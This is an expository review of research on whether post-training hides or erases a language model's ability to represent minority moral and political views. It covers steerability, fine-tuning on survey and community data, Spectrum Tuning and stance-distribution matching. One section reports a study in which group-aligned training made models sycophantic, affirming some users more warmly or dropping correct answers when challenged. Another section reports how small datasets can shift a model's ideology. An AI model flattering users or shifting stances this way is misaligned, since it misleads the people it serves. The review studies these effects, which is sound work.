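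A hidden ability may fade if training continues long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own output. Their ability to interpret those rules in a prompt lasted orders of magnitude longer before it faded too. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar pattern.

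The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects the two kinds of forgetting differently. In the grammar experiments, halving the learning rate would roughly double the time until the model stopped using a rule but quadruple the time until it could no longer interpret that rule. If the same holds for values, a developer could use small updates to shift a model's default view with relatively little damage to its grasp of the view it was trained away from.

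However, the grammar results differ from the values results in one respect. Luo and colleagues found that interpretation outlasted use by a wide margin, whereas in the CDEval experiments recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability. Values may behave differently from grammar, or the recognition test may not measure whether the model can still interpret the opposing view.

### Or did the new training teach it again?

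On the survey questions, recognition training must have done more than undo the damage from one-sided training, because steerability ended higher than it was before any one-sided training, by 20 points on politics and 36 points on religion.

The new training probably taught the model more about the task than about the views. Dierking and colleagues point out that their recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between two closely related tasks. Both prompts contain a description, a question and two answers, and the correct answer is the one that fits the description. A model that gets better at one task should therefore get better at the other, even if it understands the opposing view no better than before.

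It is harder to say how much the model learned about the groups from training. The religious training set had only 47 questions, too few to cover Protestant and atheist views on everything in the test. But the model might have learned a crude rule from them, such as choosing the more religious answer for Protestants, which would work on many of the test questions.

Two further experiments could help show whether recognition training recovers a view the model already had. The researchers could give the same training to a model that has had no one-sided training. If its steerability on politics also rose to about 66%, the training would be teaching the task, and the result would be weak evidence of recovery. They could also train a one-sided model to recognise the poles of a different dimension. If practice with questions about authority restored a model's ability to put group loyalty first,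 the training couldn't have taught it anything about loyalty, so the view must have been there already.

### Or was the format to blame?

In the one-sided training data, when a question listed two actions, the correct one was always on the same side. A model can learn from this to choose that side regardless of the rest of the prompt. It would then fail both the steering and recognition tests without having lost any knowledge of the opposing view. Recognition training would break this habit quickly, because it makes the correct answer depend on the description.

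To see whether the loss extended beyond multiple choice, the researchers removed the options and had Llama explain its view in a few sentences. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side and 4 is neutral.

| Updates of one-sided training | Steerability in multiple choice | Score in free-form answers when asked for the opposing pole |
|---|---|---|
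| 0 | 88% | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models almost always chose the multiple-choice option for the side they were trained towards, whichever side the prompt asked for. But when asked to take the other side in free-form answers, they still leaned towards it. The multiple-choice results therefore greatly exaggerate how much of their ability to take the other side the models lost.

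But format can't explain all of it, because the free-form score had lost about half of its distance from neutral by the end of training. The models still scored about 6.6 when the prompt asked for the trained pole, so the loss wasn't just a general decline in writing ability. GPT-4.1 mini's free-form answers also followed the opposing pole well for most of its training, then less well at the last two checkpoints.

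The free-form test also has a weakness, because its prompt describes the opposing view. The model could score well by applying that description to the case, even if it had nothing to add about why people hold the view. The prompt prohibited quoting or restating the description, but the model could still base its whole argument on it.

Reading answers from the probabilities of single letters is known to cause errors. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama 2 7B's most likely first letter differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In *Look at the Text* (2024), scoring the written answer instead of the first letter raised Gemma 7B's result on the same test from 30.2% to 50.8%. The problem could be worse for the one-sided models, which had learned to write out the full action instead of a letter. But steerability was at most 0.9% in the six Llama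 runs where the final model still put at least 80% of its probability on the letters, so the collapse in multiple choice was real, even if it was partly a habit.

All three explanations probably apply to some extent. On CDEval, the free-form scores suggest that much of the opposing view could still be elicited, though less easily, and that a habit of choosing one side made the loss look nearly total. On the survey questions, recognition training clearly added something new. In both cases, further fine-tuning made the opposing side easy to elicit, so the one-sided training had not blocked it permanently.

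### How one-sided is ordinary post-training?

Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many values and objectives. An ordinary assistant also learns from many examples of following prompts, including requests to play roles, which should help keep it steerable. The one-sided models had no such examples, so their fall from 88% to 0.9% is best read as a worst case.

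Mixed training does seem to harm a model's ability to follow instructions less. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) gave seven post-trained models further training on mixtures of general material and legal or medical material. It separated what a model can do under ideal prompting from what it does by default, much like the distinction between "can't" and "won't". After the legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model followed instructions about as well as before, although its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Across the study, supervised fine-tuning did the most damage, while DPO did less and could partly reverse the losses from fine-tuning. The study did not cover moral views, so it shows only that instruction-following in general can survive this kind of training.

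However, training can become one-sided even when the annotators disagree. In some RLHF runs, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. The reward models still scored the majority's pole higher on at least 83% of questions in every dimension, because they learned the pattern behind most of the labels and applied it to the rest. Under the weakest penalty, the default ended at 93% for the trained pole, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With 45% of the labels reversed, it still reached 70%. A dissenting quarter of annotators may therefore have almost no effect on the finished model's default.

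In some respects, ordinary post-training also nearly always pushes a model the same way, for example towards thorough answers. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, trained one version of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to avoid saying too little and a comparison version to answer in proportion to the question. When told to answer only what the user had asked, the first version wrote about 40 Chinese characters on average and the second about 22. The training had made the habit of saying more harder to switch off by instruction. The result concerns only length, in one small model, but it fits the pattern in the experiments on values.

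On contested moral questions, deployed assistants may be trained most consistently towards balance. The post-trained Llama model in Tam's experiments gave arguments for and against on every political prompt, even when she steered its activations. If training almost always rewards balanced answers, then neutrality is the side the model is trained towards, and every firm moral stance is on the other side, including those that most people hold. This could contribute to the loss of steerability that other researchers have measured in released models, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what the developers trained on.

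## Does fine-tuning recover a group's views or teach them anew?

When prompts fail to bring out a group's opinions, researchers can fine-tune a model on material from the group. On individual survey questions, this usually works better than a persona prompt. The model may have already learned the group's views in its original training, in which case fine-tuning only makes them easier to bring out. Or it may be learning them from the new data. Only the first case would be evidence that the views survived post-training.

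### Training on a community's own words

The earliest studies used text that a community writes or reads. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small base model, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier measured how favourable the completions were. They used these measurements to predict which party's supporters felt more warmly about each of 30 public figures and social groups in a national survey from April 2020. The results concern political attitudes, not moral judgments. The table gives each method's score with its best prompt wording.

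| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| GPT-2 with a partisan prompt | 77% |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on the tweets | 91% |
| Average sentiment of tweets that mention the surname | 93% |
| GPT-3 Curie, a larger model, with a partisan prompt | 93% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the tweets | 97% |

The model trained from scratch had only the tweets to learn from, so a model could learn nearly everything the test measured from them alone. Ordinary pretraining added about two correct answers out of 30, a gain Jiang and colleagues attribute to general information about the people named. Copying also contributed, since 65% to 70% of the fine-tuned models' completions appeared in the training tweets.

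Fine-tuning even more clearly teaches a model something new when the topic is newer than the model. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, adapted BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, to a week of coronavirus news from a single outlet. They compared its word choices, such as whether it filled in "necessary" or "unnecessary" to describe closing businesses, with the survey answers of people who relied on that outlet. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news. BERT predates the pandemic, so the increase must have come from the news. The 0.27 probably reflects what BERT had learned from Wikipedia articles about earlier epidemics.

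Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023), in *OpinionGPT*, extended community training to 11 groups defined by politics, region, gender or age. The training text comes from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, where members of a group answer other people's questions. A later version gives each group its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. The usual kind of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W:

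W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A model has dozens of such matrices, so an adapter still has plenty of room to store a few hundred new opinions. Its small size therefore doesn't show that it can only bring out what the model already contains.

Community text is also an unrepresentative sample. Germans who answer questions in English on Reddit are younger and spend more time online than most Germans, so an adapter can match its training text closely and still misrepresent the group.

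### Training on survey answers

Pollsters recruit and weight their respondents to avoid that problem. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models directly on poll results in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and 133 test questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For each question, it gives the percentage of each of 22 groups who chose each option, about 70,000 answer distributions in total. The questions cover politics, religion, news, technology and other topics, so the results mostly concern opinions.

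The prompt identifies the group through an earlier survey answer, for instance that the respondent lives in the South. The model then gives a probability m(i) to each option, and training reduces the KL divergence from the group's real shares h(i):

loss = Σ h(i) · ln(h(i) / m(i)), averaged over groups and questions

This is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares. Unlike OpinionGPT, SubPOP uses one adapter for all the groups, so the model has to use the group named in the prompt.

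Suh and colleagues tested four models on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions from surveys left out of the training data, and on the General Social Survey. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the groups' answers, before training (with the best prompt) and after training.

| | OpinionQA, prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
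|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32% to 46% on OpinionQA, although the averages in their table give 32% to 40%. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model barely beat a baseline that gives every answer an equal share. Afterward it beat that baseline easily, so it had learned more than just to spread its answers out. More than half of its avoidable error remained, assuming that no model could do better than the distance between resampled human respondents.

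The trained models also did well on groups absent from the training data. For Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 47% of the gap between the prompted model and the human limit for the 22 training groups, and 43% for 23 other groups.

The age groups provide the study's best evidence that fine-tuning can recover information about a group. SubPOP's training data has no answers broken down by age, yet training closed between 38% and 55% of the gap for the four age groups. The differences between the model's answers for old and young people also became more like the real ones, which they had not resembled before. The model must therefore have learned the link between age and opinion in pretraining. That link may be crude, such as treating older people as conservatives, but fine-tuning on other groups made it usable.

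After training, the method was less accurate for small religious groups. The error was 0.160 for Hindus, 0.159 for Muslims and 0.180 for Orthodox Christians, a group not used in training, compared with 0.096 for Protestants. Much of this error comes from sampling noise in the polls, because resampling such small groups gives distances of 0.08 to 0.09. But training also closed only 30% of the gap for Orthodox Christians. The method is therefore least accurate, and the human figures least certain, for the groups most likely to hold distinctive moral views.

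### Why training on the majority answer removes dissenters

Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B using only each group's most common answer. Its error on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 it had with prompting alone.

The loss in that case is −ln m(top), where m(top) is the probability the model gives to the group's most common answer. It is lowest when m(top) is 100%, whether 95% of the group gave that answer or only 40% did. A group that splits 60/30/10 therefore produces the same training example as a group that agrees completely, and the more closely the model fits that example, the less probability it gives to the answers chosen by the other 40%.

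A model can be better at identifying a group's most common answer and still be worse at estimating how the group's answers are distributed. In the same tests, an older system called Modular Pluralism, which uses six models trained on different communities' writing, named the wrong top answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for prompting. But its distance from the groups' full distributions was 0.285, much worse than if it had given every answer an equal share.

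Developers can avoid this without polling percentages by training on each respondent's own answer. The average loss is again lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, as in ordinary next-word prediction. When Suh and colleagues repeated each answer in proportion to its popularity, they got an error of 0.107, almost the same as with the percentages. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tunes on individual respondents from two American surveys, pairing each person's demographic profile with the answer that person gave, so minority answers stay in the training data.

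Even so, errors on rare views barely raise KL divergence, as with probes, so training will mostly correct larger errors. If a model gives a view a hundredth of its real share, the loss on that question rises by about 1.13 when 30% of the group hold the view, but by only about 0.04 when 1% do.

### Do the answers go together as people's do?

A moral outlook is a combination of views. Suppose 50% of a group oppose abortion and 30% oppose the death penalty. A model could match both figures whether none or 30% of its simulated members oppose both. People who oppose both because they reject all killing hold a minority moral position, and scoring each question separately can't show whether the model includes them.

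*Beyond Marginal Distributions* examines how answers to different questions are related. It compares OpinionGPT's adapters with persona prompts on the same small post-trained model, Phi-3 Mini. The comparison covers ten groups and 193 World Values Survey questions, with 500 sampled answers to each question.

On single questions, the adapters came closer than the persona prompts to the real answers for eight of the ten groups. The unprompted model's answers already varied less than people's, and the prompts reduced that variation further. The adapters increased it, often too much, so they tended to overstate disagreement within a group. The adapters did about as well as the prompts or better on every topic except ethical values, the topic closest to moral judgment.

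To study how answers to different questions are related, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to each question. For each pair of questions, they measured how closely the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. They did the same with the models' answers and then correlated the two sets of results, where 1 means a perfect match. They repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics.

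| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Human answers, shuffled | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did badly, and the adapters lost the advantage they had on single questions. The researchers suggest that separately trained adapters may diverge from one another, whereas persona prompts all use the same unchanged model. If so, SubPOP's single shared adapter might do better, but they didn't test it.

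The adapters failed to reproduce the relationships between questions, as they should have if they had recovered whole outlooks. This suggests that they mostly learned separate answers. But persona prompts, which can use only what the model already contains, didn't bring out much of this structure either, so this small model may not have had much to recover.

The test also provides only limited evidence about individual people. Each correlation is calculated from ten group averages, and the groups overlap, since the same person can be an American, a woman and a conservative. The researchers also sampled every answer independently, so no simulated person filled in the whole questionnaire. To find out whether a model simulates people who oppose both abortion and the death penalty, researchers would have to make it answer both questions as the same person, with the first answer still in its context.

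### Side effects on agreement with the user

Training on opinions a group likes could also make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users when it shouldn't. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with four post-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They rewrote OpinionQA questions as chat messages and generated replies arguing for each option. Supervised fine-tuning used the replies that argued for the group's most common answer. DPO used those same replies as preferred examples and replies arguing for any other option as rejected ones.

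They also tried a prompt that told the model about the user's group but didn't ask it to answer as a member, so this is a weak substitute for persona prompting. The table shows how often the four models, on average, favoured the group's most common answer on new questions.

| | Before | Prompt | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 groups | 40% | 41% | 45% | 47% |
| Democrats | 40% | 42% | 46% | 53% |
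| Republicans | 35% | 38% | 39% | 42% |

DPO helped every group but roughly doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The gains were specific to the target group. On questions where the groups' most common answers differ, DPO raised the rate at which models chose the target group's answer from 29% to 41%. Models trained for other groups chose that answer 28% of the time.

The tests for sycophancy didn't mention any group. In some, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?". In others, the model responded to Reddit posters whom the forum's members had already judged to be in the wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured the change on seven scales and found no general rise in agreement. After DPO, models trained on Democratic answers abandoned a correct answer when challenged in about 10% of cases, compared with 13% for those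 trained on Republican answers. But the Democratic models affirmed the Reddit posters more warmly, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Changes within a model often went in opposite directions, so one overall sycophancy score would have hidden around half of the change.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' manner more than DPO did. It made replies blunter in all 52 combinations of model and group, by over a point on a five-point scale. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between groups could be due to chance.

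Some of these changes look more like moral judgments than sycophancy. One poster had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital and then got into trouble over his lunch break. A model trained on Democratic answers responded that he was not the bad guy and suggested that the employer might have management problems. The version trained on Republican answers defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family, and the two parties' most common answers differ. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be applying a stance it has absorbed rather than simply deferring to the user. Their training data also includes only each group's most common answer to a question, so these models can't represent dissenters within a group.

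### How little data is enough?

SubPOP's results can't show whether a handful of examples would be enough. Training on a quarter of its data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from training on all of it, but that quarter still contains about 17,000 answer distributions, enough to teach a model a lot.

Comparing base and post-trained models is more informative. Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Before fine-tuning, it did much worse than giving every answer an equal share, because it put most of its probability on a single letter.

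| | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | General Social Survey before | General Social Survey after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Post-trained model | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

After fine-tuning, the post-trained model almost caught up with the base model on OpinionQA. Either post-training had left its information about the groups intact, or the fine-tuning data was plentiful enough to replace what was missing. The post-trained model remained clearly worse on the less familiar survey, so post-training may have done some lasting damage. Comparing the two models after ten, a hundred and a thousand examples would help separate these explanations, but Suh and colleagues varied the amount of data only for base models.

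### Does the training carry over to other moral questions?

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tests whether fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a post-trained model, on a small dataset changes its answers on topics the data doesn't cover. Training on 200 right-leaning answers about economics moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and moral reasoning. The average shift was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. Just 50 examples of left-leaning workplace advice produced a shift of 0.15. The model's answers to neutral control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

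The economics answers didn't mention criminal justice, so the connection between the two subjects must have come from earlier training, which supports the view that fine-tuning recovers what the model had already learned. The researchers also put five of the training examples in a prompt for the original model. This reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning on economics. On other subjects, it usually shifted answers in the same direction, but much less. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies associations that prompting brings out only weakly, though the comparison is uneven because the prompt had five examples and the training had 200.

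Some of the spread evidently reflects learned associations between words rather than a political outlook. When asked about literal directions, the right-trained model chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 54% of the time, compared with 47% before training and 42% for the left-trained model. The effect was smaller in an open model, Gemma 3, and hardly visible in answers to OpinionQA.

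An earlier study, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), used openly political data. After training on left-leaning answers about guns, Llama 2 7B gave left-leaning answers about the economy 97% of the time and about gender 94% of the time. After training on right-leaning answers about guns, it gave right-leaning answers about the economy 55% of the time and about gender only 18%. The model's original left lean may explain much of that difference, and some of the apparent transfer to the left could be the view it already expressed.

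Fine-tuning on one topic can change a model's answers on another without recovering a group's views, because even a little training can disrupt a model. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name coastal teams as its favourites and another to name Southern teams, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Both copies' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear political lean. After rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the Southern copy sometimes explained that marriage equality was a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, or may simply have become less coherent. To show recovery convincingly, a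 study should therefore find that answers move in the predicted direction and that the model's reasons fit its answers.

The division between left and right is among the most common patterns in political writing, so a model that infers "conservative" from an answer about taxes is recovering a large coalition's usual views. Someone who opposes abortion because they reject all killing doesn't fit that pattern. If training on a few examples of this person's views on abortion made the model favour the death penalty, the training would have transferred to a new topic but produced the wrong answer for this person. As with Mormons and coffee, a test of minority positions needs questions on which the nearest large group would answer differently.

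A good test would be to fine-tune a model on Jehovah's Witnesses' writing about holidays, voting and military service, with everything about blood removed, and then ask it about transfusions. If its answers opposed transfusions and correctly stated the exception for some blood products, the model would almost certainly have learned this before fine-tuning.

### What would a model without the view do?

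The cleanest test is to compare the model with one that was never trained on text about the view. Researchers could pretrain two small models on the same text, but remove everything about Jehovah's Witnesses and blood from one model's copy. After giving both the same post-training, they could fine-tune them on a growing number of passages in which Witnesses explain their objection to transfusions. They would test the models on details that the passages don't mention. A base model trained on the full text would provide a third comparison. The two explanations predict different things about how much data each model needs.

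| | If post-training only hid the view | If post-training erased the view |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, full text | Few examples | Few examples |
| Post-trained model, full text | Few examples | Many examples |
| Post-trained model, filtered text | Many examples | Many examples |

More examples might never help the filtered model with details that nobody could infer from the passages. The difference would then be easier to see in those details than in overall accuracy.

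The nearest existing test is the model that Jiang and colleagues trained from scratch on tweets. However, it lacked all other text as well as partisan opinion, so its lower score could reflect poorer English or ignorance of who the politicians were. The study of media diets used BERT, which had no information about the pandemic, but didn't include a similar model that had already been trained on text about it. Two other experiments are also ambiguous because neither had a comparison model that had never been exposed to the views. In one, a short course of recognition training restored one-sided models' ability to take the opposing side. In the other, fine-tuning reversed opinions that models had learned from unbalanced mixtures.

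None of these studies applies such a test to a rare moral position. Filtering a position out of the pretraining text would be difficult, because it also appears in news reports, court cases and arguments against it, and any of these left in could teach the filtered model part of the position. The experiment is practical for small models that researchers can train themselves. Outsiders can't filter a closed model's pretraining text, so the best they can do is fine-tune the model on a few examples, where the developer allows it, and test it on details that the examples don't contain.

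## How can post-training keep minority views available?

Fine-tuning can make a group's views easier to elicit, but each purpose requires suitable data and another round of training. Developers could avoid some of this work by changing post-training itself. Spectrum Tuning trains a model to match the answers of many people and sources. Stance-distribution matching keeps the usual reward training and adds a target for how often each perspective should appear.

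### Learning a person's views from examples

Before proposing a remedy, *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured how ordinary post-training affects a model's use of examples in a prompt. Some examples only remind a model of an ability it already has, such as translation. Others contain information the model couldn't have had, such as what a particular person thinks, and the model has to move away from its default answer to use them. The researchers call this ability in-context steerability. People with unusual moral views depend on it heavily, because a model's default answer usually doesn't reflect their views.

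The researchers built more than 90 tasks from over 40 datasets. The tasks include predicting survey answers, individuals' ratings and random draws of numbers, so most of the results don't concern moral judgments. In each test, the model read a description and some examples from one source, often a single person, and predicted the next answer. The researchers compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the post-trained versions from the same developers. They tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept the best result.

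Post-training lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, with no clear change in nearly all the rest. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what models learn in post-training. On eight ordinary tests of ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The post-trained models could therefore still learn from examples in general, but they were worse at using them to depart from their usual answers.

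Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models expectations that a few examples can't override, or may train them too heavily on tasks with one right answer, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning fine-tunes a base model on about 38,800 documents. Each document lists several items from one source in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of survey questions. The model learns to predict only the answers. Four fifths of the documents begin with a description of the source. The rest have no description, so the model must also learn to infer the source from the examples. Training uses each document only once, because repetition tends to make a model overconfident.

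Suppose the documents contain answers from many people, 4% of whom think eating meat is wrong. Before the model has seen any of a person's answers, it does best by giving that view a probability of 4%. If the person has already said that zoos and leather are wrong, the model does best by raising the probability to the view's share among people who gave those answers. The training therefore rewards a model for giving a rare view some probability until the evidence counts against it.

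The researchers tested the models on datasets from sources not used in training, and the table shows results for two of them. The World Values Survey rows give the probability the models assigned to individual people's answers when the prompt included some of their earlier answers. These probabilities are geometric means, calculated here from the paper's losses on the usual assumption that the losses use natural logarithms. The GlobalOpinionQA rows give the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human opinion, so lower is better.

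| | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World Values Survey, correct predictions** | | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| **World Values Survey, probability of the real answer** | | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 1.7% | 26% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18% | 1.3% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 17% | 24% |
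| **GlobalOpinionQA, divergence** | | | |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Ordinary post-training hardly changed how often the models' top answer was right, but it made two of them, Gemma and Qwen, very overconfident. They gave almost no probability to a person's real answer when it differed from their top answer. Spectrum Tuning fixed the overconfidence without making the models much better at predicting individuals' answers. Across all 15 multiple-choice comparisons with base models, it improved the probabilities in 14, but it raised accuracy in only 3 and lowered it in 2.

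The results for whole distributions are similar. Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning fit the target distribution better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. Ordinary post-training did worse than the base model in 20 of the 21. The exception was Llama on a task about drawing from an urn.

The clearest advantage of spectrum-tuned models over base and post-trained models is that they follow a description while still varying their output. The researchers set 22 tasks with many valid answers and drew 100 outputs for each, without giving examples. The spectrum-tuned Gemma model produced about 41 distinct valid answers per task, while the better of the other two produced 6. Base models produced varied outputs, but fewer than 20% were valid. The post-trained Gemma model mostly gave valid answers, but only about 5% of them were distinct.

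Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already had ordinary post-training. The average divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from base models. The test datasets were new, so Spectrum Tuning hadn't supplied their answers. Ordinary post-training had apparently left most of the relevant information in place, although the 38,800 documents used in Spectrum Tuning can teach a model a good deal about how people tend to divide. Because these scores are averages, we can also learn little from them about rare views.

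A spectrum-tuned model cannot yet replace an assistant. On general tests, it does about as well as its base model and worse than the ordinary post-trained version. It also often ignores exact requirements, such as a request to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and covering the range of human answers may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

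### Setting a share for each perspective

Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which leaves the reward objective in place and adds a second penalty. For each question that people can reasonably answer from several perspectives, the developer chooses a target distribution q, such as 20% for a minority view and 80% for the majority view. If p is the actual mix of perspectives in the model's responses, training maximises

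E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) · KL(p ‖ q)

The first two terms make up the ordinary objective. The third penalises any mix that departs from the target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger.

The ideal result combines the target with what ordinary reward training would have produced. If p_R(s) is the share that perspective s would get from reward training alone, its new share is

p*(s) = p_R(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α / Z, where α = β / (β + η)

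and Z rescales the shares so that they add up to one. This is a weighted geometric mean, with α as the weight on the target.

With two views, the calculation is simpler in odds. Suppose reward training alone leaves the minority view at 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499, and the developer sets a target of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. With a weight of 0.5, the new odds are the square root of the product of those two odds, about 1 to 45.

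| Weight on the target | Odds of the minority view | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward training alone) | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 1 to 6.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.99 | 1 to 4.2 | 19.2% |
| 1 (target alone) | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A developer who gives the target and the reward equal weight will therefore get only about a tenth of the intended share. Getting close to 20% takes a weight near 1, or an η of about 0.1 when β = 10. In this example, with the same β, reaching exactly 20% lowers the ordinary objective by only about 0.07.

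The penalty also limits how far reward training can shrink a view. Without it, the minority share falls towards zero as β grows. If η is 1, the minority share is 20% in the base model, and the minority answer receives 0.5 less reward, the share levels off at about 13% however large β becomes.

The formula changes how often each perspective appears, but not how the model ranks responses within a perspective. If most annotators reject the view that eating meat is wrong, their ratings still determine which arguments for it earn the most reward. The model might then mention the view at the target rate but defend it with the reasons those annotators find most acceptable, which may not be the reasons its holders would give.

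### From the formula to a training run

Measuring the mix of perspectives separately for each question would take many responses, so Dierking and colleagues pool all the questions that involve the same disagreement. A language model acting as judge identifies these questions and rates each response's position between the two sides on a scale from 1 to 7. Responses gain reward if their stance has been too rare lately and lose reward if it has been too common.

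Pooling the target across questions weakens the protection for any particular view. A model could meet a 20% target by giving the minority answer to every fifth question and never to the others. Someone who objects to eating meat gains nothing if the model meets the target by objecting to gambling. Dierking and colleagues argue that a pooled target is more natural because it doesn't require a model to change its stance each time someone repeats a question, but they acknowledge that their formula doesn't cover it.

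Like GRPO, the method can reward only what the model writes. Each update uses 64 responses, so a view found in 0.2% of responses would appear in at most about 12% of updates. Views this rare in the base model would be hard to make more common.

The tests so far are two runs on one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, a reward model favoured one side of one cultural dimension, while the target for a different dimension was an even split between its two sides.

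| Rewarded side | Default on that side, first checkpoint to last | Dimension with a target | KL divergence from the target, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status and earnings | 43% to 97% | Authority | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Enjoyment of recreation | 82% to 91% | Group and individual | 1.12 to 0.67 |

In both runs, the mix moved towards the target while the rewarded side still came to dominate its own dimension. But the mix remained far from the target, even though the formula predicts an almost exact match at the weight placed on the target, about 0.99. In the second run, the two goals partly conflicted because many questions involved both dimensions.

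These results are too preliminary to show that the method would protect minority moral views. Neither run had a target as low as 20%, and the judge that guided the training also scored the results. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether a model trained this way can still take each side on request.

### A mixed default or one that gives way?

Stance-distribution matching makes a model express a mix of views by default, so a user who asks the same kind of question many times will get different views. The alternative is a single default view that the model sets aside when the prompt calls for another. Dierking and colleagues came close to this with recognition training. Their one-sided models mostly kept their default view afterward but could take either side. This was also true in free-form writing, where the models took the requested side slightly more fully than before any one-sided training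 (6.63 out of 7, up from 6.28). However, about 13% of the final models' free-form responses were invalid.

A default that changes to fit the user's beliefs is better for members of a small group with a distinctive view, as it was for the user who objects to eating meat. A Jehovah's Witness preparing for surgery needs the assistant to take their beliefs into account every time. If the assistant sometimes gave other patients an answer based on those beliefs unprompted, it could alarm them.

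The better way to represent dissenters within a group depends on who is asking. A Democrat who thinks abortion is wrong can say so, and a model whose default view yields to the user's stated view will serve them well. A researcher simulating Democrats needs a mixture of answers that includes such dissenters, even when the prompt names the party. Spectrum Tuning trains for something close to this by teaching a model to distribute its answers according to a description.

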